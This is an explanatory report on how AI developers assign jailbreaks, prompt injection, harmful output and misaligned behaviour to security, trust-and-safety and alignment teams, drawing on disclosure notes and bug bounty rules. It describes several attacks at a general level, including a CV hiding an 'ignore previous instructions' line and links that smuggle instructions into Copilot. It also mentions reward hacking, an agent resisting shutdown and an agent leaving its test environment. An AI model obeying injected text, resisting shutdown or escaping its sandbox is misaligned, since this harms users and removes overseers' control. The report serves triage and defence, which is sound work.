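# Dividing responsibility for AI failures among security, trust-and-safety and alignment teams

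## The three teams and the failures they handle

At large AI developers, three teams tend to decide whether and how to act when a model does something harmful or forbidden. The security team protects systems and data against attackers and handles reports of vulnerabilities. The trust-and-safety team, which some companies call "safeguards" or "integrity", writes and enforces the rules on what users may do and what a product may output. The alignment team studies how models behave and trains them to do what their developers and users intend. The teams have different professional backgrounds and define failure differently, and some reports fit more than one team or fit none of them well.

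One such report began in November 2024, when a researcher named Dave Kuszmar found a way to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot. According to SC Media, he tried without success to contact OpenAI directly. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the company referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform where firms run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. (Both outlets were relaying the news site BleepingComputer.) He eventually took the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, a US body that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. CERT/CC then published a note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). When CERT/CC's staff tried the method, ChatGPT repeatedly removed their prompt, displayed a notice that it violated usage policies, and then answered it.

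Each team has a reason to claim this report. An outsider got round a control, which is a security matter, and CERT/CC filed it as a vulnerability. It also concerns trust and safety, because ChatGPT flagged the prompt as breaking the usage policies and the answers could have included instructions for making weapons or drugs. Alignment is involved because the model answered what its training should have taught it to refuse. OpenAI's statement to CERT/CC dealt mostly with this last problem, saying the company was working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful.

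Each team could also turn the report away. The security team could say that nobody had broken into a server or read another customer's data. The trust-and-safety team might have no account to ban, since one version of the trick worked without logging in. An alignment team can train a model to refuse more often, but it may have no way to take bug reports from outsiders.

### Security

Security teams took their methods from product security, the trade of finding and closing holes in software before an attacker uses them. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, break a security problem down into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who means to do harm, and a weakness the adversary can exploit. What the team tries to guarantee goes by the name of the CIA triad:

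- **Confidentiality** means that restricted information stays away from people with no right to it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, cite a demonstration against Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses. Planted instructions made Q produce a link, and a user who clicked on it sent the chat history to the attacker's server.
- **Integrity** means that a system does its intended job, and its data stay as they were, free of unauthorised tampering. An attacker who slips altered examples into a model's training data, so that the model later makes errors of the attacker's choosing, breaks integrity.
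- **Availability** means that people entitled to use a system can get at it in good time. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes attacks that force a model into extra computation, which can leave other users waiting.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break one of these guarantees. Outsiders who find one are expected to follow coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, the company checks the report and prepares a fix, and the details become public only after that. If the company does not answer, or if the flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can act as an intermediary. In Kuszmar's case, CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, by which time OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

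A security team hopes to fix a flaw with a patch that closes it for good. SQL injection is the textbook case. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. A parameterised query prevents this by making the database treat whatever arrives in that field as data, not as commands. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

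Attackers choose what to attack, so security teams reason from the worst case. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that ordinary use would trigger one time in a million may work every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. In security research, one working bypass is often enough to discredit a defence.

### Trust and safety

Trust and safety developed on marketplaces and social platforms, where much of the harm came from people misusing a product that worked as designed. For example, a seller can cheat buyers on an auction site without breaking its software. eBay was an early user of the name, which it gave to a group that came out of customer service.

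The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) says that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide. Content moderation gets the public attention, but TSPA's *About Us* also includes people who investigate fraud, process requests from law enforcement, and engineer systems that automate rule enforcement. It lists phishing and account takeovers among the field's problems, which a security team would also consider its responsibility.

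For a long time companies kept much of their trust-and-safety work confidential, which made it hard for practitioners to learn from each other. In 2018, practitioners shared facts and data publicly at a conference on content moderation in Santa Clara, which was a milestone. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) grew out of that conference. Security teams, by contrast, had long published flaws once a fix existed.

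For the trust-and-safety team, a failure is either a rule violation it missed or a penalty given to someone who did nothing wrong. The team can rewrite a rule, add a filter, remove content, or restrict or ban an account, but none of these changes the model. That matters little on a social platform, where offending posts come from users and banning a user removes the source. But a chatbot's offending answer comes from the company's own product, so the next user can ask for it again.

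### Alignment

Alignment teams come out of machine-learning research. Lin and colleagues trace the field's concerns to the mid-2000s, when the worry was how to keep hypothetical, very powerful future systems controllable and beneficial to humanity. Later research turned to accidents, such as harmful side effects, in learning systems that people could already build.

The typical alignment failure involves no attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is a room free of messes, and which disables its own vision so that it finds none. The robot meets its goal as written but not as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

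The team works through training. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by training on huge amounts of internet text. In a common sequence described by NIST, the developer then trains the model on a smaller set of ideal answers, gathers human comparisons between answers, and trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then trains the first model further, using the second model's scores as the reward. To teach refusal, developers collect a large set of forbidden requests and train the model to be less likely to comply with them.

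An alignment team tends to judge its work by averages over a collection of examples. If, for example, training cuts the share of forbidden requests that a model answers from 5% to 1%, the team has made real progress, but a security colleague sees a model that an attacker can still defeat. Qi and colleagues think both are right, because such training reduces accidental harm even where it fails against a determined attacker. They also think the security view can be overlooked. In one technical report on a large language model, they counted 299 uses of the word "safety" and five of "security", and none of the five referred to the security of AI.

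### Names for the failures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards forbid. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The attacker is the user, and the person at risk is often someone outside the conversation. Qi and colleagues classify a jailbreak as a breach of integrity because the attacker has bypassed the model's safeguards, but NIST puts it outside the security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's category, "misuse enablement", covers attacks that get around the limits an owner has placed on a system's use.

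When Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024, people also disagreed about whether jailbreaks mattered at all. Critics said the bomb-making answers that jailbreaks produced were too naive to be of practical use. The security side replied that a jailbreak is a guardrail failure whatever the model outputs, and that the hazard was likely to grow as models became more capable.

In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker puts instructions in material the model reads, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applicants' CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, and may follow the candidate's instructions.

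Not everyone distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection", as quoted in *Prompt Injection* (2025), a blog post by the security vendor FireTail. Cisco uses "direct prompt injection" for an adversary's own input to a model, including input meant to produce malicious content, and "indirect" for instructions that arrive through a third party. NIST headed the relevant section "Direct Prompt Injection Attacks" in its 2023 edition but changed this to "Direct Prompting Attacks" in the 2025 edition, with the jailbreak as one kind. In August 2026, OWASP again ranked prompt injection first on its list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Anyone using that ranking has to check whether its prompt injection category includes jailbreaks.

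Harmful output is content from a model that can injure someone, whether or not anybody attacked the model. Lin and colleagues mention a user relying on incorrect medical advice that stems from gaps in the training data. A policy violation is use or output that breaks the provider's published rules. It may hurt nobody, and harmful output such as bad medical advice may break no rule. Misaligned behaviour occurs when a model, without being attacked, pursues something that neither its developer, its operator nor its user asked for. The robot that switched off its own vision is an example.

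Some of these terms describe causes and others describe results, so several can apply to one event. Kuszmar's discovery was a jailbreak and a policy violation, and it produced harmful output. Teams need explicit tests to choose which term to use when assigning responsibility.

### Why a trained model upsets the division

A security team can expect to fix an SQL injection vulnerability and close the report, because the weakness and its fix are both in the code. Prompt injection reports are harder to close. David C explains that a language model has no internal distinction between instructions and data, and only predicts the next token. Engineers can try to detect injection attempts, mark which parts of a prompt are data, or train the model to prioritise real instructions. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, and he thinks there is a good chance that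 nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He advises treating it as a remaining risk and limiting what the system can do if an attack succeeds.

Intent is also harder to judge. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from what users wrote to it, and had to take it down within a day. NIST lists Tay among real-world poisoning attacks, in which an adversary corrupts what a system learns from. That would make it a case for security. But Qi and colleagues use Tay to illustrate casual users who feed a system bad inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, which looks much more like a case for moderators.

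A single weakness can also lead to several kinds of harm. According to NIST, a user who attacks a model through its prompt may want forbidden content, private information that the model holds, or control of other software that the model can use as an agent. That control can include running the attacker's own queries on a company's database. So a trick that produces offensive text in one product may expose customer records in another, and the team that first sees the text may not know that the records are at risk.

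Rules written for one discipline do not reliably cover the other. US regulators already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance that they should consider cybersecurity as well. Congress followed with legislation in 2022. Qi and colleagues cite the 2014 guidance as a reason to name both safety and security explicitly.

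The team that receives a failure report may not be the one that can fix the problem. A prompt injection report normally goes to the security team, but the fix may be a filter, new training by the alignment team, or a decision by product engineers to remove some of the model's tools. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows how a label can hinder a fix. One of the two jailbreaks worked on eight companies' chatbots and the other on seven, with almost the same wording each time. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low severity on its own, but considered them more serious because they were so widespread.

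DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot was vulnerable to both jailbreaks, replied that the model had made up the "internal parameters" it seemed to reveal. The company therefore considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but also includes it among the services on which that jailbreak worked. DeepSeek added that it would keep improving the model's protection, but did not say which of its staff would do this.

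## Deciding what kind of failure a report describes

DeepSeek and CERT/CC gave the same jailbreak different names because they asked different questions about it. At least six such questions are in use. Triage means checking a report, rating it and sending it to the team that must act. The person doing it can sensibly ask first whether data or systems are exposed, since that is the most urgent question, and ask last whether the model acted on its own, since answering that usually takes some investigation.

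### Does it break confidentiality, integrity or availability?

Red Hat, a business software company that also supplies AI models, bases its policy on this question. It classes a weakness in an AI system as a security vulnerability if someone can exploit it to compromise one of the three guarantees. It classes unexpected behaviour as an "AI safety" issue, rather than a vulnerability, if the behaviour compromises none of them and falls outside the purpose set out in the model card, where the developer describes what the model is for.

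A leak breaches confidentiality only if somebody meant the information to be secret. Most chatbots run on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. Qi and colleagues write that many system prompts now count as secrets, partly because a good one takes a lot of work. Companies differ on whether to treat the extraction of a system prompt as a vulnerability. Microsoft does not. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a report of it qualifies only if the prompt contains sensitive information.

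Integrity is harder to judge. Red Hat reserves the label "AI safety" for behaviour that falls outside a model's documented purpose but leaves integrity intact. Suppose a model card says that a model refuses to give instructions for making weapons, and a jailbreak gets the instructions anyway. The model has acted outside its documented purpose, but Qi and colleagues disagree with NIST about whether a jailbreak leaves integrity intact.

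Qi and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects the outside world from the system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They expect some events to involve both. If an attacker compromises a system and the system then injures people, the cause is a security failure and the injury is a safety failure.

### Does it hurt anyone besides the person typing?

Google's late-2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company left jailbreaks out of its bug bounty partly because a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Microsoft applies much the same test to prompt injection, and typically pays nothing for an attack that has no security impact on users other than the attacker.

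This test works well when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, but not when the victim never used the chatbot, such as someone injured by a weapon it helped to build. It also misses content that encourages users to harm themselves.

Asking whether the harm falls on someone other than the person typing can be misleading. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes links that opened the assistant with instructions hidden in the web address. When a user clicked, Copilot ran the instructions as if the user had typed them. The victim was the only person in that session. It is better to ask whether the harm falls on someone other than whoever wrote the instructions.

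### Was there an adversary?

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short value computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation and checks whether the values match. This doesn't help against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum for her version, so Alice needs a code that depends on a key she shares only with Bob. Bob receives an altered message either way, but the right defence depends on whether someone meant to alter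 it. For chatbots, this distinction places hallucinations (facts that a model has invented) under safety, and jailbreaks and prompt injection under security.

The distinction between intentional and unintentional AI failures is older than today's chatbots. Microsoft's *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019) announced a shared vocabulary for both, developed with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Microsoft later based a guide for triaging machine-learning security issues on that work, but the guide covers only intentional failures.

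A report rarely shows what anyone intended. Researchers who submit jailbreaks usually don't want to hurt anybody, and the people who fed Tay bad inputs may only have been amusing themselves. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that publishes AI tests, suggests a method that doesn't depend on intent. It compares a model's response to a plain hazardous request with its response to the same request after an adversarial technique has altered it. Triage staff can do the same by resubmitting the reported request without the technique. If the model still answers, the attack was unnecessary. If it refuses the plain request but answers the altered one, the technique defeated a safeguard.

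People apply these labels loosely. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of risks that chatbot users reported, classifies 9.27% of them under security and resilience. One of its examples of prompt injection is a user's remark that Gemini, Google's chatbot, will eventually agree that eggs are a dairy product if you insist. The problem there is that the model agrees too readily, since the user repeats a false claim openly and hides no instructions.

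### Is there a discrete fix?

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a bug bounty for safety problems that might not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It said it might reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw could lead directly to user harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Google's abuse rules make a similar distinction between security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need fixing, and abuse risks, which often come with features that people want to keep. One of Google's examples is a social app that lets users import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of users. The sensible remedy is to add a limit and keep the feature.

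This question helps with planning the work, but it is a poor way to classify a failure, because when a report arrives, nobody may know whether a fix exists, and staff may be unable to reproduce the problem. Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce one even with a well-written report and a clear video, and they could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour appeared only once in a hundred tries. Classifying failures this way would also exclude prompt injection from security, since David C expects that it may never have a complete fix. Microsoft nevertheless lists prompt injection as a vulnerability, and rates it critical when an attacker can take another user's data without the user clicking on anything.

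### Does it break a published rule?

Microsoft lists content problems separately from vulnerabilities. The content list has eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff decide whether a content report is in scope for investigation but do not rate its severity. The cause can be a malfunction or malicious use, so nobody has to determine intent first.

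Knowing that an answer broke a rule doesn't tell you how much it matters. Microsoft's list of categories, for example, includes both offensive language and weapons. Some harmful answers also fit no category. The false-information category covers content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", so a court case that a chatbot invents for a lawyer would not obviously qualify, because nobody set out to deceive. The weapons category covers only information that is not readily available to the public, so staff must check what is already published before they can decide whether an answer belongs in it.

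### Did the model do something nobody asked for?

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts some reports of this kind about agents, which take actions such as browsing or sending messages for a user. A report qualifies if an agent does something disallowed at scale on OpenAI's own website, or takes another action that could plausibly cause material harm. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google treats "alignment issues" as a content problem, along with jailbreaks, and wants people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons are better suited to reporting a model's bad answers than its bad actions.

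Read broadly, the question of whether anyone asked for the behaviour would cover every mistake. Misaligned behaviour is narrower, because the model has to be pursuing a goal. For example, Qi and colleagues mention that an agent might learn to stop its operators from shutting it down, since a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

Prompt injection can look like misaligned behaviour from the outside. A user whose assistant emails his files to a stranger knows only that he didn't ask for it. Before anyone calls this misaligned behaviour, someone has to check whether the material the model read contained planted instructions.

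### Six cases

The table applies the questions to six kinds of report. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and poisoned weights are weights an attacker has tampered with, directly or through the training data.

| Case | Breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Hurts others? | Adversary? | Discrete fix? | Breaks a published rule? | Pursues something nobody asked for? |
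|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude-language jailbreak | Disputed: only the safeguard's integrity | No | Perhaps just a bored user | Unlikely | Yes, if the rules ban rude language | No, the user asked |
| Universal jailbreak for biological weapons | Disputed: only the safeguard's integrity | Possibly many people outside the conversation | Yes | For one method, not for all | Yes | No, the user asked |
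| Hidden instruction in an email that leaks files | Yes, confidentiality | Yes, the files' owner | Yes | For the leak, not for the injection | Unclear: the attacker may have no account | No, the attacker asked |
| Invented legal citations | No | Yes, such as a lawyer's client | No | No | Depends on the wording | No, it is a mistake |
| Deliberately poisoned weights | Yes, integrity | Yes, once people rely on the model | Yes | Yes, if a clean copy exists | Unclear: the output may look normal | No, the attacker chose it |
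| Agent that leaves its test environment unprompted | Yes, if it reaches closed systems or data | Depends on where it goes | No | For the way out, not for the behaviour | Unclear: the rules are for users | Yes |

The two jailbreaks get the same answers on integrity, on published rules and on whether the model did something unrequested. They differ mainly in the harm to others. A company that sorted reports only by technique would put a chatbot that swears in the same category as one that helps someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI separates them. Its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and specifically those that only produce rude language, but the company periodically runs private campaigns on biological risks.

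Lin and colleagues would call the biological jailbreak a security failure because someone attacked on purpose. Qi and colleagues would also call it one, but because the safeguard broke, and would add a safety failure if anyone came to harm. Even Lin and colleagues' scheme, which is based on intent, doesn't fully separate security from safety. Their summary for chatbots lists jailbreaking under security and avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, so a jailbreak that produces such instructions belongs under both.

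Companies classify poisoned weights differently, even though an adversary has tampered with the system. Red Hat counts poisoning through malicious fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as a vulnerability, but gives it the lowest of its four ratings. Under its abuse rules, Google accepts a report of a planted backdoor only when the model's output is used to change a victim's account or data. A poisoned chatbot that only gives wrong answers would therefore count as a vulnerability at Red Hat but would not qualify under Google's abuse rules.

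Invented citations are the clearest safety failure of the six, and a security team can do little about them. Qi and colleagues discuss them as a problem of the lawyers' overreliance on the chatbot, and they recommend educating users and restricting reliance on AI in critical settings.

The agent that leaves its test environment is the hardest case to classify. It is a safety failure under the definition based on intent, because there is no adversary. But if the agent gets into another company's server, that company's staff will see an intrusion, and they will have to trace what the agent touched whether or not anyone meant it to happen. If triage begins by asking whether there was an adversary, the report might not reach the security staff who know how to trace an intrusion.

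### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The case for saying yes has four premises:

1. A safeguard is a security control, because a provider installs it to stop people from getting something.
2. A jailbreak is a way for an adversary to defeat that control.
3. Harm can follow.
4. A weakness that lets an adversary defeat a security control and cause harm is a vulnerability.

An online bank undertakes to keep strangers out of your account, whereas a chatbot's developer may claim only that the model usually refuses dangerous requests. Critics can therefore argue that a chatbot's safeguards aren't security controls, because nobody guaranteed they would hold. But a company that points to its safeguards in public or in court can't easily maintain that it promised nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that developers like to boast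 about models that withstand outside testing. Qi and colleagues suggest that safeguards may help in court, because under US law a company with none could be liable for the resulting harm, while a company whose users bypassed good safeguards might not be. The critics' argument is stronger against a developer that releases a model and makes no claims about what it will refuse.

Another objection is that the model works as trained. It predicts likely text, and a jailbreak changes which text is likely, so there is no faulty line of code. DeepSeek's distinction between a jailbreak and an "architectural-level vulnerability" rests on a similar idea. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) partly agrees, calling jailbreaks persistent weaknesses of systems that people control through prompts, and "not isolated implementation flaws", but it still treats them as a security threat. Similarly,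 a database that runs an attacker's commands after an SQL injection is doing what its makers built it to do. It is still vulnerable because the whole system does something its owner didn't intend to allow.

The premise about harm holds for only some jailbreaks. Google's rules exclude answers to harmful questions if those answers are already available online, and OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what a search would find does little harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to more serious misuse, including reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. The Boko Haram evidence is second-hand, and both men want developers to accept more jailbreak reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper himself sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence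 that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google's strongest objection is practical. A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so blocking them all may be impossible. It is also hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak, which matters in a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

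There is evidence for both sides. CERT/CC says various vendors changed their services to prevent the two jailbreaks it publicised in April 2025. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, these led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and the training of classifiers, which are models that detect forbidden content. On the other side, UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI could still bypass every system it tested in some way. Research by one of the two men behind the disclosure proposal also gives some support to Google's worry about numbers. It combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

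Companies can often fix a particular jailbreak, but they can't yet eliminate jailbreaks altogether. That affects how a company responds, but it doesn't rule out calling a jailbreak a vulnerability, just as it doesn't for prompt injection.

The argument therefore holds for a jailbreak that defeats a safeguard the provider relies on and gives real help to someone who wants to cause serious harm. The universal jailbreak for biological weapons meets both conditions, but the rude-language jailbreak doesn't help anyone cause serious harm. A company could reasonably treat the first as a vulnerability and the second as ordinary feedback.

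A company can accept reports of jailbreaks without deciding whether to call them vulnerabilities. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI use the term "safeguard bypass". Professional Security reports that they have proposed principles for bounty and disclosure programmes for these bypasses, starting from the methods that security teams already use for vulnerabilities. Such programmes give outsiders somewhere to send a dangerous jailbreak.

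### One event, several labels

Much of this disagreement comes from mixing up causes and results. The MLCommons benchmark separates the hazard, which is the kind of harm, from the attack, which is the technique that causes it. It defines risk separately, as a combination of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. "Biological weapons" and "role-play" can both be correct labels for one report because the first names a hazard and the second an attack. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products, also separates causes from results. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team uses one scheme for every case, and the impact it records can be on security or on safety.

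A fairly ordinary attack can need several labels. 0din, a bug bounty for AI models, describes an attacker who floods a model with long, convoluted queries until it stops responding to other people. 0din's entry for this attack has one tag for its effect on security and another for its effect on performance, along with references to attack catalogues from two other organisations. The performance tag helps the engineers who manage capacity, and their colleagues can see from the security tag that the overload may be deliberate.

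A form with one category box forces the reporter to leave out part of what happened. If the reporter of the leaking email picks "prompt injection", the people who read the report may not realise that files have already gone. If the reporter picks "data leak", they may close only the route the files took, and the next planted instruction could use another. The choice of category also determines which team sees the report, and the reporter usually doesn't know how the company divides its work.

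Barton-Cooper and Gleave found a form like this when they tried Google's in-product feedback. A user can mark a response with a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". The form has nowhere to describe the method, so someone with a universal jailbreak can report only the particular answers it produced. Google could remove all of those answers and the jailbreak would still work.

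A better form would ask separately what happened, how it happened, who could be hurt and which rule applies. It would also ask whether the request works without the trick, because reporters can test that themselves but often can't know anyone's intent. The form has to accept "unknown" as an answer, and staff need to be able to change the labels later, because what looks like an agent acting on its own may turn out to be prompt injection once someone finds the planted text. Extra fields take time, and hurried people fill them in badly. A company that gets few reports might do just as well with a free-text box and an employee who reads it carefully.

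## Giving each failure an owner

After staff label a report, someone has to act on it. The owner of a flaw is the person or team that must decide what to do about it and answer for the result. Dealing with a flaw takes at least five decisions, and whoever is best placed to make one may be badly placed to make another. A flaw may therefore need more than one owner, although people often talk as if it had only one.

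### Five decisions

When an email's hidden instructions make an assistant leak its user's files, someone at the company first has to notice the leak. The owner of detection decides what to monitor and which signals a person should look at. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident. A company where nobody owns detection will depend heavily on regulators and the press.

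Somebody then has to classify the event. It goes to the security team if they call it a prompt injection, but may join a long queue of user complaints if they call it a bad answer.

The owner of the fix chooses a remedy and sees it through. Engineers could block the address that received the files, train the model to distrust instructions it finds in emails, or stop the assistant from sending anything without the user's approval. Each leaves some risk, and requiring approval also makes the assistant more tedious to use.

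Someone has to decide whether to keep running the product with the remaining risk. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to leave a flaw unfixed or partly fixed. Companies can easily skip this step, because a company that does nothing carries the same risk without anyone having approved it.

The last decision is whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. The user whose files leaked has an obvious claim to know. The person who found the flaw, other companies with similar assistants, and sometimes a regulator may also have a claim.

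Several teams can work on each decision, but only one should be accountable for it, which means answering for the result even when another team caused a delay. If two teams are accountable, each can reasonably assume that the other is dealing with the problem.

### A responsibility matrix

The matrix below shows one workable way to divide responsibility in a company that has all three teams. An asterisk marks a cell that another team could reasonably claim. The jailbreak row covers only jailbreaks that give real help with serious harm, since the rest can be filed with ordinary feedback.

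| Failure | Detecting | Classifying | Fixing | Accepting the remaining risk | Disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious jailbreak | Trust and safety | Trust and safety* | Trust and safety* | CEO or named delegate | Security* |
| Prompt injection | Security | Security | Product engineering* | Product executive* | Security |
| Harmful output without an attack | Trust and safety | Trust and safety | Alignment* | Product executive | Trust and safety |
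| Policy violation by a user | Trust and safety | Trust and safety | Trust and safety | Product executive | Trust and safety |
| Misaligned behaviour | Security* | Alignment* | Alignment* | CEO or named delegate | Security* |

Trust-and-safety staff are better suited than security staff to classify jailbreaks. Security staff are used to judging attacks, but how dangerous a jailbreak is depends mainly on what the model's answer contains, and trust-and-safety staff judge content every day. They will need a biologist or a chemist to consult.

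The fix for a jailbreak is harder to assign. OpenAI's 2025 policy on the most severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, lists possible safeguards against malicious users, including refusal training, models that detect jailbreak attempts, human investigators, account bans and identity checks. No single team does all of that. The fix goes to trust and safety because a new filter or a ban can usually take effect sooner than retraining, which the alignment team can supply later. A company that relies mainly on refusal training should assign the fix to alignment instead. Disclosure goes to security in either case, because security staff already know how to deal with outsiders who find flaws and other affected companies.

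Product engineers should own the fix for prompt injection, because David C's advice was to limit what the system can do, and they can take a tool away from an assistant. The alignment team also has a claim, since it can train a model to prioritise real instructions. A product executive should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The head of security might want to make that decision, but in many companies can't withdraw a feature and so can't refuse the risk. The product executive may have a sales target to meet, so security needs the right to take its disagreement to the CEO.

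Trust-and-safety staff could fix harmful output on some topics with a filter, but a filter may miss bad medical advice because it looks much like good medical advice. Making the model's answers more accurate takes training.

The row for misaligned behaviour is the most contested. The alignment team understands the behaviour best, but when an agent gets out of its test environment, someone has to watch the logs at night and be able to cut its connection, which is closer to security's normal work. Security staff can also check for planted instructions before the alignment team decides whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Security also handles part of the fix, because OpenAI's list of safeguards against a misaligned model includes restricted permissions as well as training. The alignment team is still accountable for the fix, since tighter restrictions don't correct the underlying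 behaviour. Security handles disclosure because the first people who need to know may work for another company whose server the agent reached.

OpenAI handles the first minutes of such an event without a single owner. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an alert that pages the safety, security and research teams together when a critical security boundary has likely been violated. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default makes a single owner less necessary, because a disagreement among the teams ends in a pause. The post doesn't say who may restart the activity.

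The matrix assigns the remaining risk from serious jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour to the CEO or a delegate because the victims may never have used the product, and product executives seldom hear complaints from anyone but customers.

### Where reports should arrive

A company also has to decide how reports reach these owners. It could send them all to one intake run by the security team, run separate intakes for security and safety, or give a board drawn from several teams the final say.

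A single intake gives outsiders one address for their reports. Security teams also tend to have a way to track reports and experience dealing with people who find flaws. But their staff are trained to look for breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and may close all other reports as out of scope. Content reports can also get lower priority in subtler ways. For example, Microsoft's staff give severity ratings to vulnerabilities but not to content reports.

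Separate intakes send reports to the specialists who understand them. OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also separates the two. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants receive the questions and a free version of the model to attack. Anyone who finds a technical vulnerability, such as an SQL injection, has to report it under a different policy, using a different form.

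That works well for people who know which kind of flaw they have found. The leaking email is neither a jailbreak of the classifiers that the biological bounty covers nor one of the technical examples that Anthropic lists, so its finder would have to guess where to report it. Two intakes therefore need a rule for passing reports between them, or a report can leave one queue and never enter the other. The simplest rule is that the team that receives a report keeps it until another team explicitly accepts it.

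A board can see connections that specialists miss, and it can settle a dispute that would otherwise continue. But it meets when its members are free, and a member who outvoted a colleague doesn't feel personally responsible for the result. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff who assess severe risks. It has a fast track for urgent cases, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one person can still end the discussion. The group only advises, though, and OpenAI states that it cannot "filibuster" the company's leaders.

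The single intake is probably the best starting point for most companies, provided that the people running it can assign a report to another team and that team can't simply send it back. A large developer may get enough reports on biological misuse to justify a second intake. A board is useful for the few cases where the teams disagree and the stakes are high, but it is a poor place to send ordinary reports.

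### What developers publish about who decides

OpenAI states most clearly who accepts risk. For each deployment that its Preparedness Framework covers, the Safety Advisory Group reviews how capable the model is and what risk remains after safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

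The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company, the committee covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs it, and Paul Christiano, who previously worked on AI standards for the US government, joined in 2026.

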